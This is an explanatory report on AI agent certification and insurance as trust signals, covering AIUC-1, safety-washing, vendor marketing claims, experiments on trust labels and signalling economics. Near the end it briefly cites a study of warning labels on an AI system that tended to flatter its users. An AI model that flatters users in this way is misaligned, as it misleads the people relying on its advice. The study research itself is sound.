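# AI insurance and certification as trust signals, and the risk of safety-washing

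## What does an AI company mean by “insured” or “certified”?

A company that sells an AI product can use certification or insurance to have an outside party vouch for it. A certifier decides whether the product, or the company behind it, meets written requirements, and issues a certificate if it does. An insurer charges a fee and agrees to pay for certain losses if the product fails. Both practices are long established in other trades, such as fire safety and electrical goods. The versions for AI agents (AI systems that make decisions and carry out tasks without a person approving each step) mostly date from 2025 or later. Companies show these certificates and policies to customers and regulators as trust signals, which are visible facts about a company or product that others take as evidence of quality they cannot check themselves.

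Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to answer customers' complaints and issue refunds. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page on the website of one such agent, lists what the software may do in that job: access customer data, trigger workflows, call other tools, and decide when to pass a case to a person. The retailer can watch a demonstration, but it cannot read the vendor's code, and a few hundred trial conversations will probably not reveal a fault that occurs once in fifty thousand conversations. So the vendor's sales team shows it a certificate and a statement that the agent is insured. Both are marks, used here as shorthand for any certificate, seal or statement of insured status that a company shows to outsiders. The two marks may involve a standard, an audit, a certificate, an accreditation and an insurance policy, and advertising tends not to distinguish between these five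 things.

### From standard to certificate

A standard is a written list of requirements that someone can check a product or organisation against. For the retailer's agent, one requirement might be that it use only approved payment tools and refund no more than a set amount. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* works through a very similar case. It is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's July 2026 reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The company, known as AIUC, is a San Francisco start-up that publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1.

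The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the AIUC-1 audit as an independent evaluation of evidence that ends in a finding on whether the agent conforms to the standard. For the refund requirement, an auditor would read the agent's tool settings and the logs of its past payments, and a tester would try to persuade the agent to issue a refund it should refuse. The logs and the test are needed because the settings show only what the vendor intended, not what the agent does.

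Auditors also differ in how thoroughly they check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The proposal covers these companies rather than products such as a refund agent (and two of its many authors work at AIUC), but for products too, the word "audited" alone doesn't show how much the auditor took on trust.

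A certifier issues a certificate once it decides that the requirements are met. The certificate reduces a long report to a pass, which applies to a particular system at a particular time. Vendors swap models, rewrite instructions and connect new tools, so an accurate audit finding can, as Brundage and colleagues put it, become misleading within days or weeks. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to identify which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A report that refers only to "the agent" probably does not cover what the buyer will use. A pass also does not settle whether to deploy the agent, and in AIUC's worked example the institution using it makes that decision.

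Accreditation is the approval of a certifier or auditor by a higher body that checks its competence and independence. The audit firm Sensiba holds two accreditations. Its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, comes from ANAB, a US accreditation body that granted its first accreditation for that standard in September 2024. Its accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC's own programme. This was still provisional when Sensiba announced it, and the firm had begun but not finished a "witness audit", in which an observer watches the auditor at work. AIUC both accredits the auditors and issues the certificates, whereas ANAB leaves issuing certificates to the firms it accredits.

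The two established marks that an AI vendor is likely to show alongside AIUC-1 are ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's security controls, and many business customers demand it. It doesn't involve a certificate, so "SOC 2 certified" is imprecise.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | A service company's security controls | An organisation's system for managing AI | A particular AI agent |
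| Who wrote the requirements | The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | AIUC |
| Who examines | An accounting firm | A certification body | An outside auditor, with AIUC running the technical tests |
| What the vendor receives | The accountant's report | A certificate from the certification body | A certificate from AIUC |
| Who oversees the examiner | The AICPA | An accreditation body such as ANAB | AIUC |

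A vendor can therefore hold an impeccable ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while nobody outside the company has ever tried to trick its refund agent.

### What the insurance adds

An insurance policy is a contract about who pays for losses, and it contains no finding that the product works. An insurer can profit from covering a product that fails often if it charges enough or caps its payouts.

An "insured agent" means that a company has bought insurance in connection with the agent, since software cannot hold a policy itself. The retailer's protection depends on which company that is. If the vendor has bought ordinary liability insurance, the insurer pays what the vendor owes to others when the vendor is legally responsible for their loss. The retailer has no contract with that insurer and generally has to establish its claim against the vendor first. Reports of AIUC's launch differ on who is covered.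 Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) says the company offers liability cover for AI vendors and their customers. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* describes cover for the AI companies, so that they can protect their customers.

The premium is the price of the policy. If the insurer bases it on how risky the agent is, a low premium is some evidence of safety, but only to someone who can see it. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, per claim or in total. If the vendor's policy has a total limit of $5 million and one fault costs each of 500 customers $100,000, the policy covers at most a tenth of the $50 million in losses.

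An exclusion is a policy term that removes a type of loss from cover. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to restrict their liability for claims arising from AI systems such as chatbots. A vendor whose general business policy contains such an exclusion could truthfully tell customers that it is insured and still have no cover for what its AI agent does.

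The carrier is the insurer whose own capital pays the claims. Many of the specialist names in AI insurance are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies for a carrier, usually for commission, without bearing most of the losses. At Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates take on risks, a firm authorised to issue policies on a syndicate's behalf is called a coverholder. The syndicate sets the limits of that authority. According to Agent Insured, a website about AI cover, the syndicate holds the risk, so customers stay covered even if the coverholder has gone out of business by the time they claim. But if a managing general agent misjudges an AI product, it loses commission and perhaps its carrier's confidence, while the carrier bears most of the losses.

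Insurance also differs from the vendor's own promises. A warranty promises that the product will perform in a stated way, with some remedy if it does not. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified customer losses, such as those from a third-party lawsuit. Both can be valuable, and an indemnity may cover losses that an insurance policy excludes, but both depend on the vendor's ability to pay. A start-up with two years of cash cannot pay out on a $50 million indemnity. A vendor can also give a warranty and insure the cost of honouring it. *Armilla AI*, Lloyd's profile of an insurance start-up, lists an AI product warranty and AI liability insurance as separate products. A buyer who hears that an agent is "backed" or "guaranteed" needs to ask whether the vendor or an insurer would pay.

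### AIUC and the other providers

AIUC matters here because it works in both certification and insurance. The investor database Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* dates its founding to 2024 and gives its legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC. It launched publicly on 23 July 2025. Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, introduced three founders. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was the first product and go-to-market hire at the AI developer Anthropic. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, had founded a consumer underwriting business. Rajiv Dattani had been a McKinsey partner working on insurance and then chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

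The company writes the standard, tests agents against it and offers insurance. Insurance Journal reported at the launch that audit results would directly determine the cost and availability of cover, with better terms for safer systems. Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2 and presented insurance as a middle path between regulation and voluntary promises. In 2025 the company said it conducted the audits. AIUC later told the Financial Stability Board that by July 2026 outside auditors were assessing the controls, while AIUC ran recurring technical evaluations, reviewed the material and issued the certificate. In the same document, it disclosed that it has a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance.

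AIUC does not appear to be the carrier. Coverager reported policies covering losses of up to $50 million and quoted AIUC as saying that "the world's most trusted insurers" backed them, without naming any.

AIUC launched in 2025 with a $15 million seed round led by Nat Friedman's fund NFDG. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and the venture firm Emergence Capital also took part. On 22 September 2026, Neely (2026), an adviser on technology and AI governance, wrote in *AIUC $40m* that the company had raised $40 million. Neely was summarising an interview with Kvist on the outlet Latent Space and did not specify whether the sum was a new round or a total that includes the seed money. The figure is second-hand, so it is safer to cite as evidence that AIUC has attracted more capital than to use in calculations.

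Three other providers come up often:

- Armilla, a Canadian firm founded in 2020, is a managing general agent and Lloyd's coverholder that deals only in AI liability. It also evaluates the models it insures.
- Munich Re, the German reinsurer (an insurer of other insurers), has offered AI performance cover under the name aiSure since 2018, according to the directory Future Proof. It settles claims on measured performance data.
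- Testudo is a managing general agent with backing from Lloyd's. Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s* describes its product as liability cover for US companies.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing is presenting something as evidence of safety when it does not support that conclusion, whether knowingly or carelessly. The word derives from greenwashing, in which companies misleadingly portray themselves as greener than they are. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term for the same behaviour around AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Its example was a company that set out to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl may not have coined the term, since one reader replied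 that it was already familiar among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

Scholl also pointed out that greenwashing often does some good, which people tend to forget when they use the word as an insult. Hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up surely care. Similarly, an AI audit can find and fix real faults and still be safety-washing if the vendor presents it as proof of something it didn't cover.

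*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies the word more technically, to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Larger models score higher on popular benchmarks, which suggests that most of these tests measure much the same general ability. The paper extracts that shared ability using spectral analysis, a statistical method that finds the main direction in which scores on many tests vary together, and finds that many safety benchmarks largely track it. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, see its "safety" score rise and announce progress on safety when only general ability had improved. Certification is open to a similar error. If an audit mostly rewards good paperwork, the vendors with the best compliance departments will pass even if their agents handle refunds badly.

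A similar practice is audit-washing, in which a company cites an audit too narrow or too lenient to find anything serious. Brundage and colleagues warn of this danger, writing that AI auditing could devolve into a "checkbox exercise".

People use "safety-washing" for situations that call for different responses. The simplest is a false claim, such as when a vendor displays a certificate it never earned or still describes its agent as insured after the policy has lapsed. A public list that buyers can check, with penalties for lying, deals with most false claims.

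A true claim in misleading words is harder to catch than a false one, because the certificate or policy exists. Fini's *AIUC-1*, a page from a vendor of customer-support agents, says that insurance backs the standard, so that an agent's conformance "carries a financial guarantee as well as a paper one". A retailer could easily take this to mean that it will be paid if a certified agent fails, but payment depends on whether there is a policy, whom it names, its limit and its exclusions. Emergence Capital's *AIUC* also blurs the distinction between certification and insurance when it calls AIUC-1 an "insurance framework", although the standard is a list of controls and covers no losses. Neither company necessarily meant to deceive anyone. Companies can fix the problem by stating in the claim itself which system the auditor examined and when, who holds the policy, how much it pays and for what.

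Readers can also over-interpret an accurate mark. Suppose the vendor correctly states that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the retailer concludes that the refund agent is safe. By the definition above, the vendor has not safety-washed anything unless it knows about the mistake and builds its pitch on it, so there is nobody to penalize. It helps if the mark comes with a plain description of its scope and the buyer tests the agent in the setting where it will work. AIUC recommended much the same to the Financial Stability Board. It said that certificates held by a provider can inform a buyer's checks but do not by themselves show that a specific use is properly configured and controlled, and that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. A year earlier, the company had told potential customers that certification would give them "a concrete signal of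 safety and trust". The two statements are compatible, but a retailer who has read only the earlier one will expect more from the certificate than AIUC told regulators it can provide.

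## How is the status marketed, and what do customers infer from it?

Most customers will hear of AIUC-1 from a vendor trying to sell them an agent, and few will read what AIUC told the Financial Stability Board. ElevenLabs, Lovable (2026), Intercom and Ada have all announced AIUC-1 certification. ElevenLabs sells voice agents that speak with businesses' customers, Lovable sells an agent that builds apps from a chat, Intercom makes the Fin agent, and Ada sells customer-service agents. Ada describes its certificates on a page called *Trust and safety*. Intercom has also announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, in *Building trust through responsible AI*.

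The table sets their wording beside what a hurried buyer might conclude from it. The right-hand column is inference, not survey evidence.

| | What the company states | What a hurried buyer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Voice agents "can now be insured, just like any other employee", and underwent 5,835 tests | Any agent built on ElevenLabs is already insured, and it passed 5,835 tests |
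| Lovable | The coding agent meets a standard that is "independently verified, not self-attested" | Someone has checked the apps that staff build with Lovable |
| Intercom, on AIUC-1 | The certificate is "independent validation" that its AI systems are "safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready" | Fin is safe to connect to the company's refund system |
| Ada | It was the first customer-service company to earn AIUC-1, after more than 3,400 tests | Ada cleared a bar that outsiders had set |
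| Intercom, on ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited firm audited it, a milestone towards AI that is "not just powerful, but trustworthy" | An auditor tested the AI and found it trustworthy |

The employee comparison comes from a press release that ElevenLabs (2026) issued on 11 February 2026. An employer's own liability policy typically covers an employee's costly mistakes at work, and the employer knows the limit because it bought the policy. A retailer that relies on a policy arranged through its vendor may not know the limit or whether it can claim. In the press release, Kvist credits "leading insurers" with the cover without naming them, and ElevenLabs gives no limit or exclusions.

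It is also unclear which agents the policy covers. ElevenLabs tells customers that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", so a customer still has to certify its own agent. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a later explainer on the ElevenLabs website, reports that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it did this in four weeks. The trade press left out this condition. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes the policy as covering the agents that customers deploy, and Insurance Post ran the headline *AI voice agents can now be insured like employees*.

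ElevenLabs says the 5,835 tests confirmed its agents' robustness but does not say how many of them the agents failed. Those numbers should exist, since Limebear writes that the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. Buyers also cannot rank vendors by the number of tests, because the announcements do not show that the companies count the same thing. Ada reports more than 3,400 tests, while Intercom reports more than a thousand "enterprise risk scenarios".

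Lovable's certificate covers its coding agent, not the apps that users build with it, which can have faults even if the agent's defaults are sound. Users may find this distinction hard to apply, because 80% of Lovable's builders are non-technical (Stan, 2026, *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*). Lovable's staff use stronger language when they address users directly. In *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, Gustafsson (2026) tells users and their security teams that the certificate means "proof, not just promises".

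Lovable's announcement of 22 July 2026 does not mention insurance. On 11 August, Stan wrote on the news site The Next Web that customers who use a certified agent "are insured, through Lloyd's of London". Stan may have learned this separately from Lovable or AIUC. But as a general statement about certified agents, it goes further than Kvist did in February, when he described insurers as "offering" cover to companies that earn the certificate. A company can decline that offer or buy a policy that protects only itself. Stan also wrote that the certifying body underwrites the risk, although AIUC appears to arrange policies that other insurers carry. If a technology journalist can conclude that certification includes insurance, a busy buyer probably can too.

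In its announcement, Intercom describes its AIUC-1 certificate as validation that its "AI systems" are safe. In the glossary on Fin's website, however, it answers "No" to the question of whether AIUC-1 guarantees a safe agent, adds that certificates typically cover specific products, and tells buyers to ask for the report and not just the badge. The glossary is the better guide to what the certificate means, but customers have to look for it.

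In *Can I trust this AI agent?*, Ada's director of legal and privacy presents the company's role in developing AIUC-1 as a strength, writing that Ada "didn't just meet the bar, we helped build it" (Johnson, 2025). Intercom and ElevenLabs also describe themselves as technical contributors to the standard. Vendors know how agents fail, so there are good reasons to involve them. But a buyer who reads "independent" will probably assume that the standard was written by people with nothing to sell, when in these cases only the audit and testing are independent.

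Intercom describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a step towards trustworthy technology, but Schellman, an audit firm accredited by ANAB, examined how the company manages AI rather than the product itself. Intercom is open about the commercial purpose. It credits the certificate to a team whose mission is to "enable business growth through proactive security and compliance".

### How the marks reach a buyer

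Most buyers see a certificate as a small image. According to Fin, a certified company receives the certificate, the full audit report and a badge that it can place in a website footer, sales material or a trust centre. Ada's trust centre, a page where the company collects security documents for customers, holds certifications, data-handling policies and summaries of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system. Buyers can learn a good deal by opening these documents, but if they see only the badge, they learn only that the documents exist.

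Badges also make different kinds of claims look the same. Ada's trust and safety page shows four in a row, for SOC 2, HIPAA, GDPR and AIUC-1. HIPAA is an American law on health information and GDPR is a European law on personal data, so those two badges represent Ada's own claim that it complies with those laws. Only the AIUC-1 badge represents a certificate about the AI agent. Ada's heading for its security measures is "Certified by design".

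Large customers also send vendors security questionnaires about how a product handles data and attacks. Limebear tells vendors that AIUC-1 may appear in these questionnaires and in purchasing requirements. Once a questionnaire includes the certificate, the vendor answers yes or no, and the customer doesn't learn the certificate's scope, the version of the standard or the test results unless someone asks for them.

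Procurement departments have sensible reasons to want an answer in this form. The person who approves a purchase often cannot evaluate an AI agent and may have dozens of vendors to compare. Separate testing by each customer also duplicates work. If 200 customers each spent 40 hours testing the same refund agent, a single good audit could replace much of that 8,000-hour total. AIUC made this pitch from the start. Fortune (2025) described its aim as giving businesses the trust signals they already expect in cloud security. Limebear says independent standards let businesses adopt payment and cloud systems "without extensive one-off vetting".

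But some of the vetting has to be done separately for each customer because the risk depends on how that customer uses the agent. The retailer in the earlier example sets its own refund limits, connects its own payment tools and writes its own instructions for the agent. A shared audit of the vendor's product can't check those choices, and the retailer may take a yes on the questionnaire to mean that nobody needs to. The reviewer also has an incentive to rely on the certificate without checking further, because whoever approved a certified agent can point to the certificate if the agent fails. That may matter for blame inside the company as well as for any later legal defence.

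Vendors present approval as the main obstacle to sales. Stan writes that Lovable's obstacle is whether a procurement team will approve the apps, not whether they work. Johnson writes that 44% of organisations reported piloting AI in 2025 but only about 10% had moved those pilots into full production, and attributes the gap to trust. Cost or disappointing performance could also explain it, and a company selling certified agents has an interest in Johnson's explanation. Johnson also reports that one of the world's largest social media platforms ran its own adversarial tests on Ada's certified agent before committing, so at least one buyer with the staff to run such tests did not rely on the certificate alone.

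Buyers can check some claims in a public registry. On 30 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its STAR Registry, a list of cloud and AI providers' security controls, could add an AIUC-1 "Trustmark" to their entries. The same announcement lists the Alliance among the technical contributors to AIUC-1, so the registry's operator is not fully independent of the standard.

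A registry entry shows that a certificate exists, but the buyer has to work out how much it means. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc* has four entries. Two are self-assessments from July 2026, in which the company answers set questions about its own controls, mostly with yes or no. The other two are ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, which involve outside auditors. The page labels the self-assessments as such, but a reader who doesn't know the terms will see four recognised standards. According to the AIUC-1 entry, the certificate applies to "a specific AI system or product", but the entry doesn't name which one.

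Dates can be hard to interpret too. In late August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* still showed 22 July 2025 as the date when Ada's AIUC-1 entry was created or renewed, although certificates last only 12 months. Ada may well have renewed on time and the registry may have lagged, but a buyer could not have told from the page whether the certificate was current.

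In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2 and a name most procurement departments already know, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Vendors were already relying on SOC 2's reputation. Ada, for example, tells customers to think of AIUC-1 as "a SOC 2 for AI". The partnership gives that comparison some institutional backing and will probably make it easier to add the certificate to questionnaires that already include SOC 2, but it does not by itself make the tests harder. Calling the review "comprehensive" also goes further than AIUC's more cautious account to the Financial Stability Board.

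Auditors market the certificate in similar terms. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the British certification firm BSI, says the certificate helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". BSI itself audits operational controls, meaning governance, policies and processes, but does not run the technical tests.

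### How people respond to labels and seals

Researchers have run several experiments on whether certification changes what people think of an AI system. In most of these experiments, the participants were members of the public. The buyers of AI agents are businesses, so the results don't show how a procurement team would decide.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated how much they would trust the AI from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced a real Swiss certificate, the Digital Trust Label, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants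 rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had earned the label.

With the label, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. The effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The label's effect was noticeable but limited, and people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

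The study's design may overstate the effect. The same people rated the systems before and after an introduction to the label, all within a 15-minute survey, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without the label. Some participants probably guessed that the researchers expected the second score to be higher.

More worryingly, people can want a label, and trust a product more because of it, while misunderstanding part of what it certifies. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with the label, but only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom pointed out that the label gave no measure of the system's accuracy and could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 indicated that the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had assumed, compared with 11 for security.

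*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification of the AI system more than any other kind of assurance, but they understood seals of that kind least. If business buyers respond the same way, the AICPA's name could raise confidence in an AI certificate before anyone has examined the audit behind it.

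People disagree about who should issue such marks. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant thought the users of a labelling system should certify AI "quite democratically". Others worried that technical measures on a label would overwhelm or bore the public.

The results may be mixed because labels help most when trust starts low. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes earlier work proposing a "trust tipping point", beyond which a label adds nothing. The Swiss figures loosely fit this idea, since the label had a larger effect for the high-stakes systems, which people already trusted less. Later experiments fit it less well.

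Those experiments come from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). The experiments avoided the main weakness of the Swiss survey by showing the label to only some participants. In the first, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages read about a fictional system called MyJob that screens job applications. On a seven-point scale, those who saw a certification label rated it 0.95 points higher for competence and reliability, which the researchers call cognitive trust, and scored 1.1 points higher on intention to use it.

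The second experiment, with 232 people, is the closest of the three to a test of whether people can tell a strong mark from a weak one. One group saw no label, another saw the simple label, and a third saw a longer version listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from guidelines by a European Commission expert group. The longer label produced 0.55 points more cognitive trust than the simple one. The list tells readers something about what an audit should cover, but the two labels differed in their text, not in how strictly anyone had checked the system, and a lenient certifier could print the same list. When Lovable tells customers that AIUC-1 has "51 requirements across six principles", the number may impress them in the same way, however easy or hard each requirement is to satisfy.

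For the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues recruited 846 people, a sample designed to represent the United Kingdom. Cognitive trust averaged 5.06 for a labelled system and 4.27 for the same system without a label. It made no significant difference whether the system screened job applications or recommended music, which is hard to reconcile with the Swiss result. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The simple label added 0.95 points of cognitive trust in the first experiment and 2.06 in the second, with the same fictional system and the same scale.

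Participants who had seen a labelled system trusted a different, unlabelled one less than participants who had seen no labels did, rating it 3.92 rather than 4.21 for cognitive trust. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. The researchers told participants explicitly that the second system had no certificate. Advertisements rarely disclose this, but a vendor does when it answers "no" on a security questionnaire. A vendor may therefore need a certificate to avoid looking worse than a certified rival, even if its agent is just as safe.

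Experience with a product seems to weaken the effect of its label. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, participants reported more trust in a certified system than in an uncertified one (an average of 3.53 against 3.19) and slightly less vigilance towards it (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used the system, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate, and poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified. However, when the system was unreliable, the certificate made participants more likely to follow its correct advice. These figures come from OwnYourAI's summary and not from the original paper, so they deserve some caution.

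If the result holds, customers will soon notice that an agent makes frequent mistakes, whatever its badge, but not that it has a fault that occurs once in fifty thousand conversations. For rare and costly failures, the first impression may last until the failure happens, and customers' lower vigilance could delay its discovery.

The words around a mark can also change how people see a system. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word did not significantly affect how participants judged three specific scenarios. But those who read "trustworthy" expected the system to be easier to use and reported more human-like trust, particularly a belief in its benevolence. ElevenLabs' comparison with an employee could plausibly encourage similar attitudes, though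 the study did not test that phrase.

Attaching a caveat to the mark may be only a limited remedy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery reduced participants' trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations and made them a little less likely to return, but had limited effect on how far they followed the system's advice. A basic notice that the system was an AI had no measurable effect. The comparison is loose because a certificate's caveat concerns scope, not flattery, but the study suggests that a buyer could read the caveat, lower their opinion slightly and sign the contract anyway.

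These experiments tested certificates, seals, descriptions or warnings, not insurance, so their effect sizes are weak evidence of how buyers respond to a claim like ElevenLabs'. Insured status might persuade buyers more than a certificate does because, as Stan argues, someone has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail. It might also put some buyers off by reminding them that the agent can fail. A useful experiment would describe the same insured agent to three groups of procurement staff, giving one group a policy limit of $500,000, another a limit of $50 million and the third no stated limit. If all three groups trusted the agent equally, that would suggest they were responding to the word "insured" rather than to the policy's limit.

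## When does a certificate or policy reveal how safe a product is?

Customers may be right to trust a certified or insured agent more than its rivals, depending on how easily the vendor of an unsafe agent could have obtained the same certificate or policy. Economists worked out most of the relevant theory decades ago, using examples such as used cars, job applicants and drivers.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his main example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to the owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and a car of that quality is worth only three-quarters of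 the price to a buyer. If the price falls, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the price is still too high for those that are left, so no cars are sold at any price.

The market for AI agents probably won't collapse like this. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for Akerlof's Nobel prize, good sellers leave only if they value their goods at more than buyers will pay for average quality. A car owner can keep driving an unsold car, but a software vendor has little use for an unsold copy of its agent. So careful vendors will probably keep selling at the average price and cut back on safety work that customers can't see.

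Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that reduce the problem, and noted that a certifying body has to be credible.

### When only safe vendors want the mark

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer could infer an applicant's ability from their education. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education makes nobody better at the job, and each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't get y* units if y* is more than 1, and the more productive ones will if y*/2 is less than 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups.

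The same reasoning applies to certificates. Say that a mark is worth b to a vendor, in extra sales or higher prices, and that obtaining it costs c_S for a safe product and c_U for an unsafe one. Only vendors with safe products will seek it when

c_S < b < c_U

A certificate helps distinguish safe AI agents from unsafe ones only if it is harder to get for an unsafe agent. Certification involves paying the auditor, doing the engineering work needed to pass and risking failure. The fee alone doesn't separate safe agents from unsafe ones, because every vendor pays it. A $50,000 audit is no more informative than a $5,000 one if safe and unsafe agents pass both equally easily.

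For example, suppose an audit costs $20,000 per attempt, safe agents pass 95% of the time, unsafe ones pass 40% of the time, and vendors can retry until they pass. On average, a certificate then costs about $21,000 for a safe agent and $50,000 for an unsafe one. If the certificate is worth $30,000 to a vendor, only vendors with safe agents will apply.

If unsafe agents pass 85% of the time, the unsafe vendor's average cost of getting certified falls to about $23,500, so it applies too, and buyers can no longer tell from the certificate which vendor is safe.

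Rising demand for the certificate can also make it less informative, even if the audit stays the same. If large customers add the certificate to their security questionnaires and its value rises to $60,000, the unsafe vendor will find it worth paying $50,000. Part of that value may come from avoiding a loss of trust, since participants in de Almeida and colleagues' experiment trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. Spence described an extreme case in which every worker gets the required education because employers assume that anyone without it is unproductive. Employers learn nothing from the requirement, but it persists because any worker who skipped the education alone would be worse off.

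Employers in Spence's model eventually learn how productive their workers are and revise their beliefs. Buyers of AI agents will find it harder to learn how safe an agent is when the faults that matter are rare. If they buy only certified agents, they will also never discover that some uncertified ones were just as safe.

A certificate can also be too narrow to cover the risk a buyer cares about. Spence noted that a signal may be easier to acquire for people with one kind of ability but not for those with another, so it can be informative for some jobs but not others. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is probably easier for a well-run company than for a chaotic one. But if well-run companies are no better at preventing wrongful refunds, the certificate gives the retailer no information about that risk.

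More burdensome requirements do not necessarily help. In Spence's example, a requirement of 1.9 units sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 and costs the productive workers more. Similarly, a certifier that doubles its number of tests may add expense without catching more unsafe agents. If the cost rises until c_S exceeds b, careful vendors drop out too, probably starting with the small ones.

### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

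If vendors of unsafe agents don't apply, every certified agent is safe. If they do, how reliably a certificate indicates safety depends on what share of the unsafe agents the audit catches. Suppose 1,000 agents are each audited once, half of them are safe, and 95% of the safe ones pass.

| | If 40% of unsafe agents pass | If 85% of unsafe agents pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe agents that pass | 475 | 475 |
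| Unsafe agents that pass | 200 | 425 |
| Chance that a certified agent is safe | 70% | 53% |
| Chance that a failed agent is safe | 8% | 25% |

Before seeing any certificate, a buyer would put the chance that an agent is safe at 50%. Passing the stricter audit raises that chance to 70%, which is useful but still leaves three in ten certified agents unsafe. Passing the lenient audit barely changes it. These figures come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that an agent is safe by the ratio of the pass rate for safe agents to the pass rate for unsafe ones. That ratio is about 2.4 for the strict audit and 1.1 for the lenient one.

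In both columns, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, but buyers seldom see failures. They see agents without certificates, and most of the vendors of those agents may never have applied for one.

Repeat attempts weaken the strict audit. If attempts are independent and vendors can try three times, 78% of unsafe agents will eventually pass, and the chance that a certified agent is safe drops from 70% to 56%. In practice, a vendor would probably fix something between attempts, which could make the agent safer or teach the vendor what the auditor looks for.

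The share of all agents that are safe also matters. With the strict audit, a certified agent has a 96% chance of being safe if nine in ten agents are safe, but a 21% chance if only one in ten is. A buyer who hears that certified agents rarely fail therefore also needs to know how often uncertified ones fail.

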